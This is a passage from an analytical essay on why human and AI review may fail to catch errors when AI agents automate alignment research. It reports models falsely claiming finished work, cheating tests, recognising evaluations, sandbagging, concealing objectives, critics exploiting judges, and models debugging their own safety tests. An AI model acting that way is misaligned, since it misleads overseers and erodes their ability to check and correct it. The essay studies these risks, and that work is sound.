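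Recchia and colleagues also revisited a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, though this may be because people talk longer about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and they know fewer such things with each new model.

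Better models also make it more reasonable to defer to them. A reviewer might object to 60% of wrong answers and, by mistake, to 10% of right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, two thirds of the reviewer's objections are justified. If it is right 95% of the time, only about a quarter are, and colleagues will learn to ignore them. Consistent with this, a review of 106 experiments that Recchia and colleagues cite found that when the AI system was better than the people, teams of people and AI typically did worse than the AI system alone. Dropping the reviewer would then raise average accuracy, but it would also remove whatever chance the reviewer had of catching the remaining errors.

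### Mistakes that no person would make

Reviewers know what human mistakes look like, and many of their checks exist because people have made those mistakes before. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make different ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming and saves it as `scheming_test.py`. If the model being tested can see the file name, the name can reveal the test's purpose, and good behaviour is then only weak evidence that the model doesn't scheme. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might read the test carefully without checking what the file is called.

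This mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. Others could be harder to spot, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't perceive. A model might recognise a test from its style, and reviewers wouldn't know what to check.

The worry depends on models picking up such hints, and there is evidence that they do. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, according to OpenAI's report on the model. The figures were 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of the two models before it.

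The file name is hypothetical, though, and I know of no count of how often real agents make errors of this kind or how often reviewers miss them. Strange mistakes can also be easier to see. Before training, Wen and colleagues' model supported some of its answers with nonsensical or irrelevant evidence, and reviewers noticed. The danger is probably greatest when a model makes an unfamiliar mistake after training has taught it to look competent.

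A mistake in a method of measurement does more damage than a mistake in a single result. If agents begin to devise measures of alignment, Bowkis and colleagues expect a hidden flaw in one measure to spread to all later research that relies on it.

### Claiming to have finished

The most common fault of this sort in current models is reporting that work is complete when it isn't. The rates mentioned earlier, 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, come from impossible programming tasks, where testers know any claim of success is false.

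Apollo Research measured the second figure. OpenAI confirms it in its report and gives 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on any of Apollo's other tests for covert action.

The figures for Anthropic's models measure attempts to cheat the tests, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. An online summary called *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives a rate of 45% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Instructions not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5% for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports 37.5% for that model without the instructions and 20% with them. All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts.

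Impossible tasks are a deliberately extreme test. Figures from ordinary work are far lower, but they have not clearly been improving. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that in programming work, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though rarely in absolute terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate at about one in 400 real tasks that OpenAI drew from its employees' work. The count covers any action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI's examples include making up research results.

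A problem that occurs in one in 400 tasks is easy to miss. Someone who inspects 100 tasks at random has a 78% chance of seeing no cases, while a company that runs 100,000 tasks would have about 250. In a chain where each AI system helps build the next, one set of invented results in the evidence about the next system could matter more than the average quality of the rest of the evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. For instance, a false claim that a program works is easy to refute by running the program. They worry about what happens when the same habits carry over to work that nobody can check by running it.

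### Better models and AI critics

There is a reasonable case that the situation is improving. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 makes things up and flatters users less than its earlier models and other leading models do (Mashable, *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026). These are the company's own measurements of how often known faults occur, and they don't cover how many of the remaining faults a reviewer would catch. I would want an experiment like Wen and colleagues' on a current model before concluding either way.

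The stronger counterargument is that reviewers no longer have to work alone. AI comments helped people find flaws in summaries years ago, and models can now find errors that experts struggled with. OpenAI tested its models on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. The bugs had taken experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, and its results were less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longest. On a second test of 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, the best of the three models scored only 5.8%.

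AI critics can already save a great deal of work. But OpenAI could score these tests only because people had eventually found every bug in them, so the results are little evidence of whether critics can catch errors that everyone has missed.

Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence that critics can counteract the selection of hidden errors during training. In a second version of their maths experiment, a critic argued that each solution was wrong before the judge voted, and was rewarded with the share of votes against the solver. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its best accuracy of 74.7%, compared with a best of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge. When the researchers made the judge weaker still, letting the solver reply to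 the critic made up for it.

The selection argument applies to critics too, because they are also rewarded for convincing someone. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every case, because the judge favoured long answers. They had to limit the critic to 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a real flaw clearly. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that those tasks were too easy for the model, so it had little to learn about real criticism.

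A critic trained in this way also needs some ability to find mistakes. One study cited by Kenton and colleagues found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, the same model acted as both solver and critic. It could still expose many of its own errors, presumably because finding a flaw in a finished solution is easier than avoiding it. If the model could not recognise a mistake in either role, the critic would not expose it.

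## When the checker shares the mistakes of what it checks

A critic cannot expose a mistake that it would make itself, so developers might ask a different model to check the work. This helps less if the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make the same mistakes because of a shared cause, such as similar training data.

Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker repeats one in ten of the model's errors. In general, if both are wrong with probability $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the checker repeats a share of

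$$p + \rho(1-p).$$

With a correlation of 0.56 between the two models' errors, the share of the model's errors that the checker repeats rises from 10% to 60%. If both models improve until they are wrong 5% of the time and the correlation stays the same, the checker still repeats 58% of the model's errors, although there are fewer of them.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. The models come from three companies, and each was right at least 91% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

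### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, and the researchers found no public information connecting the two models.

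Models probably agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The reason hardly matters when one model checks another, because an error that both models make still gets through.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

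Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them. Both would be right on 81%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of the 1% that both got wrong. If the real models agree on 87%, the score is 0.30. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.)

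Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. Accuracy still predicted agreement after they controlled for company and architecture.

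The newer results from Hossain and colleagues fit this pattern. Among six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The average between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. The experiment does not show what causes this pattern.

The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 on a molecule problem to 0.50 on a route-planning problem. A low correlation on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same models will check each other well on another.

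### Nine judges worth two

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

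independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. This matters for a safety assessment because reviewers are most likely to stop checking when every judge agrees. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

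Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. People disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges would.

### How similarity distorts an AI judge's marks

A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark that answer as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the answer key was wrong. In a chain, the successor is usually the stronger model, so its judge could pass the errors they share and penalise some of the successor's improvements. Developers who train the successor on those verdicts will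 teach it to repeat its judge's mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers from 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model). Judges generally gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer can't remove this bias just by choosing a judge from another company, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

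Similarity may also affect what a student can learn from its supervisor. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training produced larger gains when the weak supervisor and the strong student made different mistakes. A supervisor that knows things the student doesn't can teach it those things as well as draw out what it already knows. But the finding is a correlation, and to show that the differences cause the gains, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

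### Ten studies and one assumption

The same problem arises when people combine studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. They give no numbers, so I invented the numbers below, which apply to any kind of misalignment, not just scheming.

Suppose developers initially think the next agent has a 50% chance of being misaligned. Each study is a test that an aligned agent always passes and a misaligned agent passes one time in three, so each pass triples the odds that the agent is aligned. If the studies are independent, ten passes multiply those odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, and the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.002%.

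Now suppose that all ten tests assume that the agent behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does in situations resembling exams. There is a 10% chance that this is false, in which case any agent passes every test. A misaligned agent then passes all ten with a probability of $0.9 \times 3^{-10} + 0.1$, which is barely more than 0.1, while an aligned agent always passes. The chance of misalignment after ten passes is

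$$\frac{0.1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 9\%.$$

| Studies passed | If independent | If all share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.00000003% | 9.1% |

After about five studies, more tests of the same kind add almost nothing. But one more 3-to-1 study that doesn't depend on the assumption would reduce the 9.1% to 3.2%.

The 9% figure depends on how the assumption fails. If its failure turned every test into a coin toss, ten passes would be strong evidence that the assumption was true, and the chance of misalignment would be only about 0.01%. The dangerous assumptions are those whose failure makes every result look good. A program that selects research for favourable results is likely to select for these assumptions.

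Even if each of the ten studies reports its result and uncertainty correctly, the assessment can be far too confident because someone multiplied the results together.

### Why the dependence is hard to find

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to three sources. The first is the agents' shared weights, training data and training methods, including reward models whose biases they inherit. The second is biases that human reviewers share. The third is the research process, whose shared assumptions, methods and concepts would remain even if every paper had a different author. Adding agents from a second AI developer would partly address the first source but not the other two.

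Some of these links are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity. Others don't show up when reviewers compare papers two at a time. Suppose that each of three studies has an even chance of being wrong, and that the number of wrong studies is always odd. Any two of them look independent, yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent. The links can also change. If the conclusions of many papers depend on agents lacking some ability, a new agent that has it can invalidate them all at once.

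Oversight methods that divide a task into parts don't solve this problem. In debate, the parts form a deductive argument, so if every part is true, the conclusion is true. But in a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and people can't combine the parts without knowing how they depend on each other. If ten claims are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods are not suitable for evaluating whole safety assessments.

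### Whether alignment methods fail together

Developers often plan to use several safety methods at once, so that if one fails, another still works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the methods failing independently. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

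Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see how much the methods' weaknesses overlap. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, which all take few resources to use with current models, are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

Some of the conditions, such as collusion between AI systems, require something like bad intent. Two others could produce honest mistakes. Judging work may not be much easier than doing it, which would undermine the three cheap methods and debate. A model may also generalise from its training in unexpected ways, which threatens every method except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

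Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and changes the activity inside a model associated with concepts such as honesty. They judge that unexpected generalisation is the only weakness the two methods clearly share. But researchers do not yet know whether debate works in practice, let alone whether it can be combined with current training.

They call their analysis exploratory, and its details are unreliable. For instance, their table lists iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two methods that share a weakness also may not fail in the same cases. The analysis is more useful for deciding where to look for shared failures than for estimating how likely they are.

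### Using models from different developers

The most obvious remedy is to mix models, which sometimes helps. Adding weaker models brings in judges whose mistakes differ from those of the leading models, but who are also wrong more often. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On safety questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models from different companies. On a more general set of questions, those three did better, at 93.3% compared with the mixed panel's 91.5%.

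Tests on other kinds of work have produced similarly mixed results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as would be expected if the models' errors were independent. In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026), mixed teams found diagnoses that teams from a single company had missed. But on one dataset, Gemini and Claude were both wrong and outvoted a correct OpenAI model often enough to cancel out these gains. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of small models did worse than the best single-model team in six of eight comparisons.

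It makes more sense to choose models by how much their mistakes differ than by who made them. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams chosen for both quality and different mistakes consistently beat teams chosen for quality alone. For tasks that are hard to supervise, though, developers would have to rely on error correlations measured on easier tasks with known answers.

A low average correlation between judges' votes can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that one group of judges with a similar bias failed together. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable.

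### Different evidence, and maps of what depends on what

A panel of any size will also miss a mistake in the question it has to answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software, where every checker judges a program against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If ten judges from ten companies review an agent's results on exam-like tests, they may all agree that it passed, even though the tests may be the wrong ones.

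Using different kinds of evidence helps with this. Suppose that five of the ten studies rest on the assumption about exams, and the other five rest on an unrelated assumption that also has a 10% chance of being false. The second five might study the agent's internal activity. If the agent passes all ten, the chance that it is misaligned is about 1% instead of 9%. This only holds if the two assumptions are unrelated. If the same agents designed both sets of studies, they may have made the same mistake in each.

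Another remedy, suggested by Bowkis and colleagues, is to write the dependence down in a Bayesian belief network. These diagrams, which engineers already use in safety cases, link each piece of evidence to the assumptions behind it and give a probability for each link. In the ten-study example, a network would give the correct 9% if it included the assumption about exams. Without that assumption, it would give 0.002%, with no sign that anything was missing. Developers could also add an entry for unknown shared causes. Even a 1% chance that some hidden flaw makes every test passable would keep the estimate from falling below about 1%, however many studies they ran. This helps limit overconfidence, although nobody knows what the right percentage is.

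Using fewer studies would make the map simpler. An agent could pick the most important papers, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent write a few new papers that summarize the lessons of the whole collection. Developers would score these by how well a second agent could predict the collection's conclusions from them. This would give people less to read, but a faithful summary would keep any false assumption that the whole collection rests on.

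People may be the best source of different errors. In Kohli's experiment, panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the nine models, although this is a rough estimate based on pooled answers. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) tested pairs of programs written for the same problem. On one problem, pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one improved reliability about twice as much as pairing two AI-written programs. In some groups of programs, the human and AI versions failed together less often than independent programs would. But people could solve these problems on their own, and a human check adds much less when the reviewer needs an AI system to explain the work.

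## What human reviewers stop understanding

Someone who fully understands a piece of work can do it, follow it step by step, verify the result, and tell which questions it should have answered. People can lose these abilities at different times. For example, a reviewer who needs an AI system to explain the work may still be able to check the result.

### Checking a proof that nobody can follow

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The known proofs split the problem into hundreds of cases, too many for a person to check by hand, so a computer checks them. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version for a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules. A sceptic only has to trust this program and confirm that the formal statement of the theorem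 expresses the intended claim, and doesn't have to follow the argument.

A proof assistant can check a formal proof written by an AI system even if no mathematician can follow it. But before developers can prove that Agent N+1 is honest, someone has to define honesty in a formal language. If the definition requires only that the agent never assert anything it represents internally as false, an agent that misleads people by leaving things out would satisfy it. The proof assistant would correctly confirm that the agent meets the definition, but people would still have to judge whether the definition captures honesty.

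Similarly, a reviewer can rerun the code from an agent's experiment and get the same numbers without knowing whether the experiment measured the right thing.

### From author to funding body

An author practises all four abilities daily, and some of Anthropic's staff have already stopped doing part of that work. One employee said in 2026 that they had written no code themselves for about five months. Anthropic expects people will stop writing code entirely once AI-written code is as good as theirs. By the middle of that year, many of its staff believed the quality was already roughly equal.

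A reviewer still reads each change and can ask why it is there. In the later role that Bowkis and colleagues compare to a funding body, people see finished projects and decide which to continue. Human funders don't follow every step of the research they pay for either, and rely on referees, rival laboratories and reputations. In a chain of AI systems, though, most of the referees and rivals would also be AI systems.

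People would then contribute mainly by knowing which questions to ask. Anthropic considers this and judging which results to trust to be people's remaining advantage, but its own data suggest the advantage is shrinking. Its researchers found 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 won 64%.

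Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. In 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The judge might also favour suggestions it would have made. The results show improvement on a narrow test but don't show that models choose research questions better than people do.

### More work than anyone can read

In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Spending an hour reviewing each fix would have taken one person about 20 weeks, which helps explain why human review has become a bottleneck. Even if nobody followed each fix, people could tell from the falling error count that the fixes worked, but not whether one had caused a different problem elsewhere.

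Research rarely comes with such a clear count. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much of it people could read. He assumes 10,000 AI researchers that each produce 1,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second. Their daily output is

$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 10^{12} \text{ tokens}.$$

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about $10^8$ words per day, averaged over the week, which is about one ten-thousandth of the AI output. If that output grows as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, by a factor of 3.3 a year, the share they could read falls to about one millionth after four years.

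These numbers are rough and assume that the agents are hardly ever idle. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the readers would cover only 1%.

Nobody needs to read everything, though. Much of the output would be false starts and routine logs, and a random sample is enough to reveal common faults. Someone who reads 300 reports has a 95% chance of coming across a flaw that affects one report in a hundred.

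Human review helps only if the reviewer recognises the flaw, and the text may not reveal it. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools that read the model's internal activity found signs that it had recognised a test in 29% of transcripts. The model said so in only about 1%, so a person who read every transcript would have missed most of these cases.

Volume also affects how carefully people read. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to face pressure to review large amounts of AI work quickly. Lermen says people tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds turn out fine. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are at the end of a shift. Reviewers with a long queue of work from a good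 model face nearly the same conditions.

### Why people defer to automated advice

Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied this problem for decades under the name automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for evidence. It leads to two kinds of error, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* defines in a discussion of hiring software. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

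*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

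Another experiment measured errors of omission by having ten breast-screening readers examine the same cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 39% with its prompts and 71% without them.

Both experiments included far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice could be quite different. The problem also occurs with human advice. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, the doctors' accuracy fell by about the same amount.

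Training doesn't seem to remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial couldn't measure how much it helped.

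Adding a second person may not help either. *Check the box!* describes flight simulations in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. People did better when experimenters told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Making people responsible for the overall result also helped. These measures are easy to adopt, but they depend on the person being able to verify the output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when verification is harder, so the bias should be worst on tasks that are hard to supervise.

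Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors that Sánchez describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. AI assistance had worked much better in screening trials, where a system points to a spot on an image and the doctor can look again. Sánchez suggests that a diagnosis in fluent prose is harder to use because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. The trial did not test this explanation. If this explanation is right, it undermines the assumption behind most scalable oversight, that judging work is easier than producing it.

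### How relying on AI affects a person's own grasp

Reviewers usually learn to judge work by doing it, and AI assistance can interfere with that. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers took part, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and those without it averaged 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill needed to notice that AI-written code is wrong. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average.

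Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it about that code averaged 86%. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better students may simply have asked better questions.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced. Each of 35 participants wrote one small program alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

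| Code | Planted errors found | Average time per error found | False alarms, as a share of all errors marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 37 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 60 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds | 12.7% |

Someone who reviews an agent's work is in the situation described in the bottom row. Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code.

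For small programs, using the chatbot can still be worthwhile. It saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching the resulting code for errors took only half a minute longer. That delay could be longer in a system that nobody can read in one sitting. Participants did not use the saved time to test the chatbot's code more thoroughly, and ten admitted checking it only superficially.

People only partly notice when they understand less. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating to the code they wrote alone and the code they wrote with the chatbot. Higher ratings were associated with finding errors faster, so the ratings were somewhat informative. In another experiment, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with reading code increased reaction times, a measure of mental workload, by 11.2% without improving comprehension. Participants did not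 report a heavier workload.

Not every study finds harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares trials with opposite results. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, those who had AI help later performed worse without it, and the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial of 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. People who used it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that the risk depends mainly on how much thinking people hand over. It found that feedback encouraging learners to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand over less.

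These experiments are about learning, and there is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. Sánchez found one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found precancerous growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it matters for a chain of AI systems because developers count on experienced researchers to review later steps, and by then those researchers may have done little of the work themselves for years.

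### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers can test reviewers by hiding a flaw and seeing who finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a blind test that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They had trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found the objective.

Reviewers have done worse on harder tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. The team classified one model correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80 hours with more tools. In the first round, it wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

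Opponents had built these models to fool investigators, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. But the investigators knew what kind of flaw to look for, and ordinary reviewers don't know that. The results also can't provide a reliable detection rate, because the test involved only one team and so few models. Repeating the test to see whether reviewers are improving is hard, because people who have learned the answer can't retake it.

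For failures of helpfulness, a more relevant test would plant mistakes in research instead of in a model. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty outputs without warning them. If they missed fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to catch subtle ones. The author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form, though a similar one might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would also show which kinds of error reviewers tend to miss.

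### Models that help with their own evaluation

Reviewers also lose track of how a model is being tested when the model helps build the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model and its safety tests, acknowledged that staff under time pressure had used the model to debug the software that evaluates it. The report warned that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it.

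An honest mistake could do similar damage. Suppose a test keeps crashing on long conversations, and the model fixes it by ending every conversation after 20 turns. The test stops crashing, but it no longer covers faults that appear only after turn 20. The test's designer would remember why it included long conversations, but a reviewer who had only approved the design might think the fix was sensible.

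Developers can't avoid this problem by asking staff for their overall impression. Bowkis and colleagues note that a safety assessment could rest implicitly on a survey of research staff, and they refer to one in the same system card. Such a survey would draw on a lot of experience with the model, but impressions can be wrong. Anthropic suspects that its staff overestimated how much AI had raised their output when they reported a fourfold increase in March 2026.

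### Arguments built on concepts that people lack

Bowkis and colleagues expect that research on aligning very capable systems may eventually rely on arguments that people cannot follow at all. An agent could use concepts that no human field has developed. It could also rely on a rule of thumb learned from patterns in vast amounts of data and be unable to explain in words why the rule holds.

Agent N might define a quantity from Agent N+1's internal activity and report that systems with a low value do not scheme. People could check that low values had accompanied good behaviour in earlier systems. But they could not tell why the link existed, so they could not judge whether it would hold in a more capable system. If they called the quantity "honesty" for convenience, they might also start to assume it had the other properties of honesty.

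People can sometimes learn unfamiliar ideas. A physicist from 1850 could have learned quantum mechanics with a good teacher and a few years of study. But teaching takes time, and a new agent may introduce another set of concepts before people have learned the last one. Reviewers could test their grasp of a new concept by using it to predict the results of experiments they hadn't seen. A failed prediction would show that they hadn't understood the concept, but they might also predict correctly without understanding it if the new cases resembled the old ones.

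### Condensing research for people to check

One response is to give people less to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent periodically condense a body of research into a few new papers. If people can read only one ten-thousandth of the material, the agent would have to condense a million pages into a hundred.

If developers score the papers by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions, papers that a person would find useless could still score well, because that agent may already know much of what they leave out. Developers could instead ask people to predict the conclusions, which would be slower but would measure what reviewers understand. Developers would still have to ensure that the agent writing the papers did not leave out a result that should have worried them.

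Another approach sends people only the cases that need attention. Lermen mentions a Google DeepMind proposal in which monitors that use little compute pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. This could save reviewers a lot of reading, but they would never see a mistake that no monitor flags as uncertain. Lermen objects that the approach needs a reliable AI overseer, which alignment research has not yet produced.

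Bowkis and colleagues also suggest simpler aids, such as making agents point out the important decisions in their work, but they expect such aids to fall short because human judgement is limited. With the shortened test conversations, this aid would help only if the agent listed the 20-turn limit as a decision rather than treating it as a routine repair.

### Trusting a process without following it

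People rely on many things they don't understand. Few programmers read the machine code their tools produce, and few passengers could check the design of an aircraft. By this reasoning, reviewers need not follow every step if the process has proved reliable.

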